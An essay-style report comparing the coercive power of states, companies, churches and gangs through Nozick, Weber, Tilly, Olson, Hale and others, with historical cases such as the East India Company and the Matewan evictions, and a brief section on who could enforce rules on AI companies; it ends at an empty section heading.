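# Coercive power among states, firms and religious bodies, and what it means for regulating AI

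## What coercive power is and who can hold it

Coercive power is the ability to make others comply by threatening them with harm or loss. National governments hold a great deal of it, since they can tax, fine and imprison. Companies, religious bodies and armed groups also hold some, in amounts that have varied enormously over the centuries. One holder's threats often work only because another is ready to enforce them. People who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now need to know who holds coercive power, because they need to know who could enforce those rules.

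### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most modern discussion starts from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simplifying a little, breaks his account into six conditions. One party coerces another when all of these hold:

1. The coercer wants to stop the other person from doing some act.
2. The coercer communicates something to that person.
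3. The message is that, if the person does the act, the coercer will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it.
4. The person finds this credible.
5. The person refrains from the act.
6. Part of the person's reason for refraining is to make the consequence less likely.

A successful mugging meets all six conditions, where the act is keeping one's wallet. The last two concern the victim's conduct and motives, and they exclude some cases that look like coercion from outside. *Coercion*, Kiener's encyclopedia entry on the concept, points out that on this account a robber has not coerced a victim who takes the gun for a fake and hands over the money out of pity.

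Someone can coerce in this sense without having coercive power. A successful bluffer does so with nothing behind the threat, a case that *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Nozick's essay, takes from the essay's opening pages. A party can also have coercive power without coercing a particular person. The state threatens everyone with punishment through criminal law, but most people never consider robbing a bank, so the threat didn't stop them from doing it. The philosopher Scott Anderson therefore focuses on the coercer, asking whether that party can use force or an existing difference in power to enforce its decisions about what others will do. This focus is more useful for comparing institutions. On this view, coercive power is the ability to make credible threats and carry them out, whether or not anyone is currently giving in to one.

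A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than some point of comparison, which philosophers call the baseline. A proposal that would leave the person at or above the baseline is an offer. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but his own best-known example shows that this description is ambiguous. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, because refusing leaves the slave no worse off than on any other morning, but it is a threat of violence if the baseline is what the slave is entitled to.

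When the two baselines diverge, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr wanted preferences to decide in every case, but then every electricity bill is a coercive threat, since customers would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book remains the standard treatment, tied coercion to morality instead. For him, a threat coerces if it would leave people worse off than they ought to be, typically by violating their rights, and if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. This account handles the slave owner case well, but under it a lawful tax demand or a police officer's order to drop a gun would no longer count as coercion. A comparison based on it would therefore miss lawful state power.

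A wide definition is therefore better for comparing institutions. Coercion is getting someone to comply by threatening to make them worse off than they would otherwise be *or* than they are entitled to be. This includes some odd cases, such as a baker who raises the price of bread after a year of keeping it steady, but they are so mild that they hardly affect any comparison. Calling something coercive in this sense does not condemn it.

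### Wealth, persuasion and force

Money alone lets its owner make offers, and someone who refuses an offer is normally left where they were before. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) discussed a big bank that was strong enough to push other banks into a cartel, but he did not call this authority. In his view, it would become authority if the big bank's managers could issue orders, supervise how the other banks carried them out, and expect obedience whatever the orders contained. He added that the transition is gradual, with "intermediate steps between mere indebtedness and debt slavery".

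Those intermediate steps matter a good deal for companies. The philosopher Joan McGregor argues that bargaining power is enough for coercion when the weaker party has no alternative, the stronger party can influence whether the weaker one suffers some serious harm, and the stronger party takes advantage of this. David Zimmerman's example is an employer who offers starvation wages on an island while preventing the inhabitants from building boats. The Stanford Encyclopedia seems right that any coercion here lies in stopping the boats, and that the employer merely profits from it by offering low wages. On either view, what matters is *exit*, the option of leaving the relationship or territory to escape a threat, and what people would lose by leaving. An employer of modest means who controls an island's only harbour has much more power than a rich one whose workers can leave by ferry.

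Firms can also get their way without threatening anything, because others depend on their investment or services. Political scientists call this structural power, and in practice it is hard to tell from coercion. For example, a plant's owner might say before a union vote that the plant will close if the union wins. Nozick counts this as a threat if the owner would rather stay open but commits to closing in order to swing the vote. It is a warning if the owner would choose to close after a union win anyway and says so only to inform the workers. The case is disputed when the owner would choose to close if the union won but announces it to influence the vote. A company that talks of leaving a country over a new law could be in any of these three positions, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

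Persuasion differs from both wealth and threats because it changes what people think of the act itself, whereas a threat leaves their opinion alone and attaches a penalty. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes taking what one wants by physical force from making someone give it. Soldiers who carry off a farmer's grain use brute force, but they coerce him if he delivers it so that they will spare the barn. On this view, violence coerces only when the victim can see it coming and can avoid it by giving way. Not everyone draws the line so sharply. The philosopher J. R. Lucas called imprisonment the paradigm of coercion, and police officers making an arrest combine orders with physical restraint. This report treats force as one of several sources of coercive power, and the one behind the gravest threats.

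### Weber's definition of the state

In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) distinguished states from others who can threaten by defining a state as a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a definite territory. He defined the state by its means rather than its aims because states have pursued almost every aim imaginable, and no single aim is common to all of them. He thought states use force as a last resort when other methods have failed, not as their usual way of governing.

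The word "claim" is there because no state does all the violence in its territory; muggers and nightclub bouncers use force too. The state successfully claims the right to decide who may use force. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1947, a posthumous English translation) gives the example of a father's right to discipline his children, which was once an independent authority that could extend to life and death and is now something the state permits. A mugging is therefore no evidence against the state's claim, but police in a district no longer investigating muggings would be some evidence against it.

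In Weber's definition, force is "legitimate" if people believe it is, so a brutal government can meet it if enough people treat its orders as binding. This belief helps rulers, because an order that people follow only because it is expedient is much less stable than one they think they ought to follow.

A state's power is hard to avoid because it is tied to territory. A club has authority over people who joined it and can resign by letter, but a state claims authority over nearly everything that happens inside its borders, including the acts of foreigners. Most of its citizens became members by birth, and to leave they have to move to another country that agrees to admit them. Weber noted that churches can also acquire members by birth, but that control of territory has never been as essential to them.

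### Five questions and a demand for 1,000 dollars

Weber's definition picks out states and says little about how to rank the rest. Five questions allow a comparison between any two holders of power:

- How severe is the worst sanction?
- What does exit cost?
- How many people are within reach?
- Whose force backs the threat?
- Who can overrule it?

Imagine an American woman who works in a warehouse, belongs to a Catholic parish, and sells bicycle parts online from a rented workshop. In one week five parties each demand 1,000 dollars from her. The tax office wants unpaid tax, her employer wants payment for a damaged forklift, and her bishop wants a contribution to the cathedral roof. The online marketplace wants a penalty fee over a disputed sale. A local gang wants protection money. (Few bishops today would make such a demand on pain of exclusion, but suppose this one does.)

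| Who demands it | Worst sanction | Cost of exit | People within reach | Force behind the threat | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax office | Seizure of wages and property; prison for evasion | Emigrating and giving up citizenship, with past debts still due | Everyone in the country | The state's own | Courts and legislature of the same state |
| Employer | Dismissal and a lawsuit | Finding another job | Its workforce | The state's, through the courts | Courts, labour regulators, legislature |
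| Bishop | Exclusion from the sacraments | Loss of a community; for a believer, perhaps of salvation | Catholics in the diocese | None | Superiors in the church |
| Online marketplace | A closed account and a frozen balance | Starting again elsewhere without reviews | Perhaps millions of sellers in many countries | Its own control of the software, and the state's for the rest | Courts and regulators in each country |
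| Gang | Arson, injury or death | Abandoning the workshop and moving away | A few streets | Its own | The police, if able and willing; a stronger gang |

The ranking of the rows depends on which column is used. The gang has the most severe sanction and the shortest reach, and the marketplace is close to the opposite. Combining the columns into a single score would require deciding how many closed accounts equal one burnt workshop, and there is no good way to do that.

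The bishop's power is the easiest to underrate. Weber called this kind of power "hierocratic" coercion, which works by granting or withholding religious benefits. Its severity depends almost entirely on what the woman believes. If she thinks her salvation is at stake, the bishop's sanction may frighten her more than prison. If she has quietly lost her faith, he has no officers to send after her, and the sanction will lead to little more than some awkward conversations.

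The employer's threat depends on the state once the worker refuses to cooperate. If she keeps turning up after her dismissal, the firm will call the police to remove her as a trespasser, and if she won't pay for the forklift, it has to ask a court to make her. In *delegated coercion* like this, a private body's threat works because the state enforces its claims under property law, contract or a charter. The American economist and lawyer Robert Hale thought that ordinary property rests on delegated coercion. The marketplace relies on the state less from day to day, since an engineer can close an account without calling anyone. But its ownership of the servers is also a legal right that the state enforces, and a court can order the marketplace to restore the account.

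The tax office and the gang are alike if we compare only their sanctions. One of Weber's examples of a person whose commands others obey is a Bedouin chief who levies contributions from caravans passing his stronghold. A gang that has collected from the same streets for years without police interference has begun to enforce its own order in a territory by threatening violence, as Weber's political groups do. It may call the payment a fee for security. In a street where arson is routine, the gang's demand would count as an offer rather than a threat under the statistical baseline, as with the slave owner.

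The two differ most clearly in the last column. The woman can contest her tax bill before a judge, and the tax office will normally obey if she wins, but the judge belongs to the same state and has no force except the state's own. The employer and the marketplace already have someone above them who could compel them, whereas a government, inside its territory, is constrained only by its own internal divisions and the willingness of officials to respect them.

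### Who can make an AI company comply

The same comparison applies to AI companies, meaning the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A rule binds such a firm only if someone can make it comply. As Thomas Hobbes explained in 1651, whoever performs first under an agreement has no assurance that the other side will follow, because without fear of some coercive power "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle men's ambition" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*). An AI company takes this risk when it delays a model for safety and trusts its rivals to do the same.

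Governments are the obvious candidates to hold coercive power over AI companies, but the companies can also put pressure on governments. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists ways each side can strengthen or weaken the other. A company can deter strict oversight by threatening to relocate. A government can restrict a company's access to advanced chips or threaten to cut it off from a state-backed electricity grid. The paper illustrates these possible mechanisms with a few cases but does not establish who would win a serious confrontation.

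If the government would win, there is a second problem. A state that can cut off a company's electricity for skipping a safety test can also do so when the company refuses to help it watch its own citizens. If the company gives in, the state gets the use of its models too. In 2026 a dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic over what each could demand of the other reached the courts. John Locke made the general objection to Hobbes's remedy in 1689. He argued that people who submit to a ruler's unlimited will are in more danger from "one man who has the command of a hundred thousand" than from a hundred thousand men acting separately, because they have disarmed themselves and armed him.

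## Theories of who coerces whom

Hobbes and Locke disagreed about how far to trust a ruler, but both assumed that whoever commands the soldiers has the most power to coerce. Many social scientists agree, and have tried to explain how rulers gained control of force and what they do with it. Others object that most adults take far more orders from an employer than from a police officer, and that landlords and large investors can make people comply too. If private owners hold comparable power, a government may be unable to enforce its rules against a large company, or may not dare to try.

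### How rulers came to control force

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the American sociologist Charles Tilly compared states to protection rackets. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges people for reducing it. He thought many governments do the same when they provoke or invent foreign dangers and then collect taxes for defence against them. He also thought governments' own demands are often the biggest danger to their citizens' livelihoods.

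He took the economics from the historian Frederic Lane. Suppose a prince can keep out foreign enemies and control his subjects for 50 million pounds, but collects 75 million in taxes to do it. Lane called the extra 25 million tribute. But a merchant who pays this prince 10 pounds for safe access to world markets, while his foreign competitors pay their own princes 15, gains 5 pounds. Some people who pay for the racket therefore have good reasons to support it.

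In Tilly's account, nobody planned the European state. To raise the money to defeat their rivals, kings built tax offices and courts and disarmed the lords who stood in their way. For a long time their use of force was hard to distinguish from crime, since they licensed pirates and expected soldiers to live off civilians. The Tudors broke up the great English lords' armed retinues and razed their fortresses. Cardinal Richelieu began doing the same in France in the 1620s, but the crown took about another fifty years to gain a real monopoly of force. Monarchs still needed local magnates to govern for them. When ordinary people resisted hard enough, rulers had to concede rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies.

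Weber's definition of the state depends on what the state's subjects believe. Tilly preferred a more cynical test from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who held that an authority is legitimate to the extent that *other authorities* will probably back its decisions. By this test, a court order is legitimate if the sheriff will carry it out and the governor will send troops if the sheriff can't.

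Tilly's essay drew on long historical work, mainly on France after 1600, but he admitted that it offered "no evidence worthy of the name". His pattern may also be specific to Western Europe. The sociologist Miguel Centeno argued in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that the wars of independent Latin America mostly left governments in debt and no stronger than before. Tilly had already partly answered this objection by arguing that European rulers had to get the means of war from their own populations, whereas a government that gets its weapons from a foreign patron can survive without building the same institutions. This answer preserves the theory but limits it to rulers who depend on the people they tax.

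A monopoly of force could in principle also grow out of ordinary business. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined people without a government who pay private agencies to protect them. Eventually, clients of two agencies quarrel and the agencies disagree about who is right. If the agencies fight and one always wins, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins near its own headquarters, people move house or change agencies until each agency has its own territory. If they are evenly matched, they eventually agree to obey a common court to avoid more fighting. In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system of enforcement. Bakeries don't merge in this way because second-rate bread still feeds people, whereas a second-rate protector is little use against a neighbour who has hired the strongest one.

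The dominant agency then stops outsiders from punishing its clients by methods it considers unreliable. In the book's moral scheme anyone may resist an unreliable punishment, so the agency claims no special right to do this. But only the agency is strong enough to act on its own judgement every time, which gives it a monopoly in practice. The outsiders can no longer threaten to punish clients who wrong them, so the agency owes them compensation, and the cheapest way to compensate them is to protect them as well. Nozick concluded that the agency has then become a minimal state without violating anyone's rights.

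The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard objected that no actual state had begun in the way Nozick describes. His chapter, which appears online as Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, treats Nozick's story as an attempt to justify the state by an "invisible hand". Rothbard is surely right about the history, but Nozick was answering anarchists who think that every state must violate rights. One possible history in which a state arises without violating rights is enough to refute them, though it does not justify the governments that exist. For comparing real institutions, the useful part of Nozick's account is his explanation of why sellers of force tend towards monopoly when most other sellers do not.

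### What a bandit gains by settling down

It is not obvious why a ruler with a monopoly would stop short of taking everything. The economist Mancur Olson found an answer while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country (*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, 1993). One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a large roving band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though the bandits robbed them and left, while Feng stayed and kept taxing them.

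Olson argued that people produce little when the next gang may take all of it. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take a regular share, and his victims will work because they keep the rest. He also has reason to prevent murders, since they reduce the number of taxpayers, and to pay for anything that raises his tax revenue by more than it costs. If he receives a third of any increase in national income, he will spend on roads or irrigation until the last dollar spent raises national income by three dollars.

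A simple model illustrates how much a ruler will take if he wants as much tax revenue as possible. Suppose a territory would produce 100 without taxes, and output falls by 1 for every percentage point of tax because people work and invest less. Output at tax rate *t* is then 100(1 − *t*), and the ruler collects 100*t*(1 − *t*). He collects 9 at a rate of 10%, and the same amount at 90%, when output is only 10. The most he can collect is 25, at a rate of 50%, when output is 50.

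Now give him a quarter of all income left after tax, perhaps because he owns a quarter of the farms.

| Tax rate | Output | Tax revenue | Ruler's quarter of after-tax income | Ruler's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 6.25 | 31.25 |
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| 33⅓% | 66.7 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

He now maximises 100*t*(1 − *t*) + 25(1 − *t*)², which peaks at *t* = 1/3, and output rises from 50 to about 67. Cutting the rate from 50% to 49% loses him only 0.01 in revenue, because the lower rate applies to a larger output. But it raises total after-tax income by about 1, and he gets a quarter of that. So he keeps cutting until another point off the rate would lose him as much in tax as he gains on his farms. Everyone else keeps about 33 between them, compared with 25 under a ruler who owns no farms.

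Olson used this reasoning to compare dictators with democratic majorities. A majority can tax everyone, as a dictator can, but it wants lower rates because its members also earn a good part of the country's wages and profits. In the model above, the ruling group's best tax rate reaches zero once the group earns half of all market income. Olson and Martin McGuire proved more generally in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996) that a majority with a large enough share of market income redistributes nothing to itself and provides an ideal level of public goods. Small groups have much worse incentives. A lobby whose members earn 1% of national income bears only 1% of any damage it does, so it gains from pressing for favours until they cost the country a hundred times what the lobby receives.

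All this assumes that the ruler expects to stay in power. If a mill is worth 1,000 and pays 50 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to fall within five years can get at most 250 by taxing it but 1,000 by seizing it. He may promise not to seize it, but no judge in his territory can hold him to that, and investors know it. A dictator who expects to fall soon therefore acts like a roving bandit, and Olson thought subjects had selfish reasons to wish their king a long life. Olson did not expect dictators to accept legal limits voluntarily. In his view, limits appear when no leader can defeat all the others and their followers are too intermingled for the country to be split into small dictatorships. His main example was England after 1689.

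The ruler in this model gives orders and his soldiers obey. Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast thought this assumed away the hardest part. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), they started from a society in which several people have armed followers and none can disarm the rest. Peace holds because each receives privileges, such as a trade monopoly or the sole right to form certain organisations, that would lose value in a war.

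North, Wallis and Weingast argue that most societies in recorded history have kept order by giving people who could start a war privileges worth more to them than fighting. Suppose one general has the only licence to run a port, another has the only licence to mine copper, and each licence brings in 10 million a year. A war would damage trade so much that the winner would be left with 12 million a year and the loser with nothing. With an even chance of winning, each general could expect about 6 million a year from fighting, so both keep the peace. If a reformer then opens both businesses to competitors and each general's income falls to 5 million, each does better on average by fighting, since the winner can cancel the reform. A minority of societies, most of them rich, have instead put the armed forces under unified political control and let almost anyone found a company or a party.

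Olson could reply that his arithmetic applies to any ruling interest, including a coalition. That works only if the coalition acts as one, and armed men who distrust each other often don't. The theory of privileges has a different weakness, which is that it can seem to explain everything. Whether or not the generals fight, a defender can attribute the outcome to the size of their privileges. But defenders can point to the reformer in the example, where they make a testable prediction that opening markets quickly in a country with several armed factions will raise the risk of violence.

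### Owners and employers

*Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) reviews a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted a government that would stop private people from compelling one another and otherwise leave most of the economy alone. Hale answered that such a government would still constantly coerce people on behalf of owners.

His example is a man with no money who needs to eat. No law forbids eating, but property law forbids him to eat any particular loaf unless its owner agrees. He could grow food or make goods to sell, but in a settled country the fields and machines already have owners. Each owner can set terms for lifting the prohibition, and for a man with only his labour to sell, the usual terms are to work for one of them. On a smaller scale, a customer who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is buying legal permission to eat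 them.

Workers can also coerce employers by threatening to leave, and Hale thought fear of this was one reason employers paid more than bare subsistence. He described income generally as "the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons." Handing a factory to a ministry or a union would therefore change who exercises constraint without reducing the amount. Hale did not mean "coercive" as an accusation, and he warned that people often refuse to call an influence coercive only because they approve of it.

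One of Hale's examples illustrates the baseline problem. A driver tells a pedestrian that he will stop his car before it hits him if he is paid 1,000 dollars, and that otherwise he will do nothing. Stopping is a positive act, so the driver is technically offering help for a fee, but everyone would call it a threat because he has a duty to stop. Hale saw that many people use "coercion" only for threats to break a legal duty, and he thought this made the word useless for judging a legal system. Under that definition, every legal system forbids private coercion, however harshly owners treat everyone else.

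The libertarian Robert Nozick argued that a person's choice is still voluntary when other people limit their options, as long as those people acted within their rights. He imagined 26 men and 26 women who all agree on how desirable each of the others is as a spouse. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last man and woman can marry only each other or stay single. Nozick thought they still marry voluntarily, because nobody has wronged them. He thought the same of a worker who must take a job or starve, provided that everyone whose choices limited the worker's options acted within their rights. Murray Rothbard, another libertarian, went further and wanted to keep the term "coercion" for physical violence. In a chapter on Mises Daily, he criticised Friedrich Hayek for stretching the term to include a nagging wife, since her husband can leave.

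Hale's best reply to Rothbard is the example of a man who quietly takes a loaf of bread. He has hurt nobody, and the police who drag him away use force. Rothbard would say they are defending the baker's property. This may well be right, but it shows that the dispute is about who is entitled to the bread. Nozick's test also cannot classify anything until that question is answered. Nozick and Hale could agree about what will happen to a worker who refuses every job but disagree about whether anyone has wronged him.

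Under the wider definition of coercion, an employer usually makes an *offer* to an applicant and a *threat* when dismissing someone who already depends on the wage. Hale calls both coercion, along with nearly every purchase, so his usage is too broad to rank anyone's power. His point about enforcement is more useful, because an owner's threats are much weaker if the police won't act on them.

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson looked at employers' power over workers who have already taken the job. She argued that government exists wherever some people can give others orders backed by sanctions, and that it is private when those in charge can treat their decisions as none of their subordinates' business. Most American employers can dismiss people for any reason the law does not specifically prohibit, and in many states that includes what workers do or say in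 their free time. The state supplies much of this authority through the default rules of employment and company law, so this is delegated coercion again. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay with very different politics, also notes that private organisations impose terms, such as workplace policies, that would seem draconian if a state imposed them.

That essay also describes these private organisations as competing with one another. Competition was central to the economist Tyler Cowen's comment in Anderson's book, which argued that an employer who behaves like a dictator loses staff to one who doesn't. Anderson answered that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. The comparison is unfair to most employers, because an Italian who emigrated gave up a country and a language, while an engineer who resigns during a boom may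 lose nothing. But someone who has a sick child and gets health insurance through their job may put up with a great deal to keep it. Anderson's argument is convincing wherever workers would lose a lot by leaving, and researchers can measure how often that is the case in a given industry.

### Power without a threat

The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained how businesses come to have structural power. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he observed that the public depends on businesses for jobs and investment, and that governments in market economies must induce businesses to invest because they cannot command them to. Officials who want to be re-elected therefore consider what business wants even before it lobbies them. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business. Singh and Reuel report that the technology industry contributed 17.7% of Singapore's GDP in 2024, so ministers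 there know without being lobbied that a slump in the industry would hurt the economy.

Business nevertheless loses quite often. *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), David Vogel's history of American business lobbying, describes how Congress passed major environmental and safety laws around 1970 over strong corporate opposition. A defender of Lindblom can reply that governments' dependence on investment limits how far they go without deciding each vote, and that it has more effect when the economy is weak or a firm could easily move. This reply is reasonable, but it makes Lindblom's claim a matter of degree rather than a general law.

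It is harder still to detect power that prevents a conflict from starting. Steven Lukes, a British political theorist, set out three ways of looking for it in *Power: A Radical View* (1974):

1. Watch who wins open disputes.
2. Look at which disputes never reach a decision, because someone keeps them off the agenda.
3. Ask whether people fail to object because someone has shaped what they want in the first place.

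Steven Lukes relied heavily on Matthew Crenson's research on two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed an air-pollution law in 1949, but Gary, which depended on one company, U.S. Steel, did not pass one until 1962. The company hardly took part in the debate. Crenson thought its reputation for power had been enough to keep people from raising the issue.

Critics find the third question dangerous because it lets a researcher treat contentment as proof of domination. If the people of Gary had valued their jobs above clean air, the city would have looked much the same. Lukes accepted that such claims need a comparison showing what people would otherwise have wanted or done. The second city supplies one, though two cities can differ in many other ways. He also reserved the word "coercion" for compliance that someone secures by threatening a deprivation, so his third kind of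 power is not coercion by his own definition.

In the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of power, ideological, economic, military and political, and argued that none of them always decides the outcome. A church has ideological power through its influence over what people find meaningful. Mann defined political power as centralised regulation of a territory, and separated it from the armed force that usually supports it. Gianfranco Poggi, another sociologist, objected to this separation, since a government's regulations bind people only because it can use force. Mann replied that many past states had little control over the soldiers in their territory, and that modern armies sometimes overthrow the governments that pay them. The distinction therefore seems worth keeping, because a government can have a full set of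 laws without controlling the armed people in its territory.

### A company town evicts its strikers

Suppose a coal company in the 1920s owns a whole valley, including the mine, the miners' houses, the store and the only road. The miners' leases end when their employment does. When they strike for a union, the company tells them to be back at work by Monday or lose their homes. Half go back, and on Monday armed men evict the other families.

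Nozick discussed almost this situation in a footnote about a private "town". If the owner acquired the land rightfully, people who choose to move there have no right to a say in how he runs it unless he grants them one. By his test, the company is taking back its own houses, and the miners who returned to work did so voluntarily. Hale would say that the company used property law to coerce the miners, who had been trying to coerce the company by striking. Nozick and Hale could agree on every event in the eviction and still disagree about the word "coercion" and the justice of the company's title. Evidence that the company had obtained the valley by fraud would change Nozick's verdict but not Hale's description.

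On the wider definition this was a threat, because the families end up worse off than if the company had left them alone. The company may still have been within its rights.

Other disagreements are about facts. Anderson and Cowen would want to know what a miner would lose by leaving. If a nearby mine is hiring and pays the same, eviction is mostly a nuisance. But if the mine owners share a blacklist and the family owes three months' wages at the company store, the company governs the family in nearly every respect that matters. An economist with the payrolls and the store's account books could settle much of this disagreement.

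Someone who follows Lukes would ask why the miners were quiet for ten years before the strike. They may have been satisfied, or they may have been too afraid of eviction to organise. Comparing them with miners who did the same work but owned their houses would help distinguish these explanations. If the homeowners struck often and the tenants never did, fear of eviction would be the more likely explanation. Showing that the company had shaped what the miners wanted would also require finding out whether they still rejected unions after moving elsewhere.

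A company that collects the profits, the rents and the store's takings has a large stake in the valley and good reason to keep its workers healthy and its roofs sound. If the coal will run out in three years, the company loses most of that incentive, and Olson's reasoning also predicts that it will stop making repairs well before the mine closes.

The governor sends troops to protect the eviction. Lindblom would suspect that he fears losing the mine's jobs. North, Wallis and Weingast would look for a bargain between the governor and the owners that gives the owners privileges the miners lack, including the right to form organisations. Or he may just enforce every valid lease. One way to test these explanations is to ask whether he would also send troops for a widow who wants to evict a tenant from her only spare house. If he would, the company's importance probably had little to do with his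 decision.

The biggest factual question is who the armed men work for. If they are sheriff's deputies with a court order, the company has coerced the miners with the state's force, which it could not have done if the sheriff had refused and nobody had overruled him. If they are the company's own guards and the sheriff cannot stop them, the company has military power in Mann's sense, and the state's claim to decide who may use force has failed in that valley.

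In May 1920, private guards from the Baldwin-Felts detective agency evicted the families of miners who had joined a union from coal-company houses near Matewan, West Virginia. The police chief, Sid Hatfield, sided with the miners and challenged the guards' authority to carry out the evictions. Ten people died in the gunfight that followed, including the mayor and seven of the guards. The conflict spread, and in 1921 thousands of armed miners fought deputies and volunteers whom the coal operators had helped pay for. The fighting stopped when federal troops arrived, and most of the miners gave up without shooting at them. Neither the companies nor the miners could match the federal government's force, but it had left the valleys to the companies for years before it intervened, and the companies still owned the houses after the troops left.

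## Companies and churches that commanded force

The coal companies of West Virginia hired dozens of guards, but other private bodies have had far more coercive power. The English East India Company eventually employed more soldiers than most European kings did, and in 1077 a pope with hardly any army kept a German king waiting barefoot in the snow. The histories of such bodies are the place to look for evidence that companies or churches can hold coercive power that no state has lent them.

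### A trading company that taxed and judged

On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I gave the London merchants of the East India Company a charter with a 15-year monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The charter was at first mainly a licence to trade, but in 1661 Charles II added the right to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers and to try people living in the Company's settlements. The historian Philip Stern coined the term *company-state* for a chartered trading company that also held armies, courts and territory. He argues that the Company was already a government in the seventeenth century, when it held little more than a few port towns.

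According to the National Army Museum in London, the East India Company's three regional governments, in Bengal, Bombay and Madras, each had only a handful of guards until the 1740s, when rivalry between Britain and France spread to India. In 1764 about 7,000 Company troops defeated nearly 40,000 men at Buxar. The next year the Mughal emperor, who had been on the losing side, granted the Company the right to collect taxes and run the civil courts in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. In return it promised him 2.6 million rupees a year. The local ruler formally kept control of criminal justice until the Company took it over in 1790.

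Land tax then paid for soldiers, who conquered more people to tax, much as in Tilly's account of European kings. The Company had about 70,000 soldiers after it reorganised its armies in 1796, and Cartwright's *The Armies of the East India Company* puts their eventual strength at over 250,000. Some counts for 1857 reach 350,000, but they include regiments of the British Army and nearly 39,000 military police.

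To a farmer in Bengal, the Company was the state. It could take his land or jail him, and he had almost no one outside it to appeal to. It kept collecting land tax through the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people. Many Company officials hoped to make a fortune and sail home within a few years, so they had the same incentives as Olson's roving bandits.

### How Parliament took control

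In 1772 the Company ran out of money and asked the British government for a loan. Until then, according to a booklet from Basildon Heritage, shareholders' meetings had influenced policy in India, and people could get votes by buying shares. Parliament lent the money with conditions, and over the next 85 years it took away the rest of the Company's powers.

| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
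|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Named a governor-general and council for Bengal and authorised a royal court in Calcutta | Its trade monopoly, taxes and armies |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control, run by ministers, to direct civil, military and tax policy | Its trade and most appointments |
| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other British merchants and asserted the Crown's sovereignty | Its monopoly of the China trade and of tea |
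| 1833 | Ended its trading altogether, from 1834 | The administration of India on the Crown's behalf |
| 1858 | Transferred its government and armies to the Crown | A shell that paid dividends until 1874 |

The Company did resist when Charles James Fox proposed a bill in 1783 to hand its powers to commissioners chosen by Parliament. It campaigned hard against him, George III let it be known that he would treat any lord who voted for the bill as an enemy, and the Lords rejected it. Parliament then passed the milder Act of 1784.

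In 1787 British ministers expected war with France and raised four regiments for India, which they expected the East India Company to pay for. The danger passed, and the Company's directors refused to pay. The Company had far more troops in India than the Crown did, but nobody suggested using them against the government. The dispute went to lawyers and then to Parliament, which declared in 1788 that the government's Board of Control could make the Company pay.

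The directors gave in because they lived in London, within reach of the courts, and their charter came up for renewal every twenty years. Their officers were British subjects with families and property at home, and the Royal Navy could close the sea route. The Company could coerce millions of Indians with its own soldiers but could not use them against Parliament. It relied there on money, votes and friends at court, which were sometimes enough to soften a law.

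In 1857 much of the Bengal Army mutinied, and the Company needed British Army regiments to put the rebellion down. Parliament ended the Company's rule the following year. The Company's European soldiers could join the British Army or take a discharge with a bounty and a passage home, and according to FIBIS, a family-history society for British India, about half chose each option.

### Why company-states arose and disappeared

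The Company was one of several of its kind. In *Outsourcing Empire*, Phillips and Sharman (2020) argue that such companies drove European expansion from the seventeenth century more than states did. In their account, rulers wanted a share of distant trade but lacked the money and officials to pursue it. A letter from London to India took about six months, so someone there needed the authority to sign treaties and use force. A merchant who paid for a fort would also protect his competitors' ships. A monopoly solved that problem because the company that paid for the fort also collected the profits.

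Asia suited the chartered trading companies because the rulers of many of its great land empires cared little about controlling the sea and were willing to let foreigners run a port. In the Atlantic, European navies were closer and unlicensed traders were harder to keep out, and the Dutch West India Company went bankrupt in 1674.

An Independent Institute review of the book calls the history of company-states "a balancing act between power and profit". Companies had to spend more on armies and governors as their territory grew, but their trade did not always grow too. By the late eighteenth century, critics such as Adam Smith and Edmund Burke were attacking companies for acting as both merchant and sovereign, and governments had become better at borrowing and administering for themselves.

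Debt explains the end of the Dutch East India Company well. The Dutch state took it over in 1796, when the company could no longer pay its debts. Debt explains the English company's decline less well, because Parliament took away its trade in 1813 and 1833 and left it the expensive task of ruling India. Merchants in Liverpool and Glasgow had lobbied for years to enter that trade. Rival businesses and new ideas about government probably mattered more in the English case than the cost of the army.

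Like many people who write about technology firms, Singh and Reuel cite the Company as an early example of a private body with state-like powers. The Company got those powers by royal charter, though, and could lose them the same way.

### A private army in Russia

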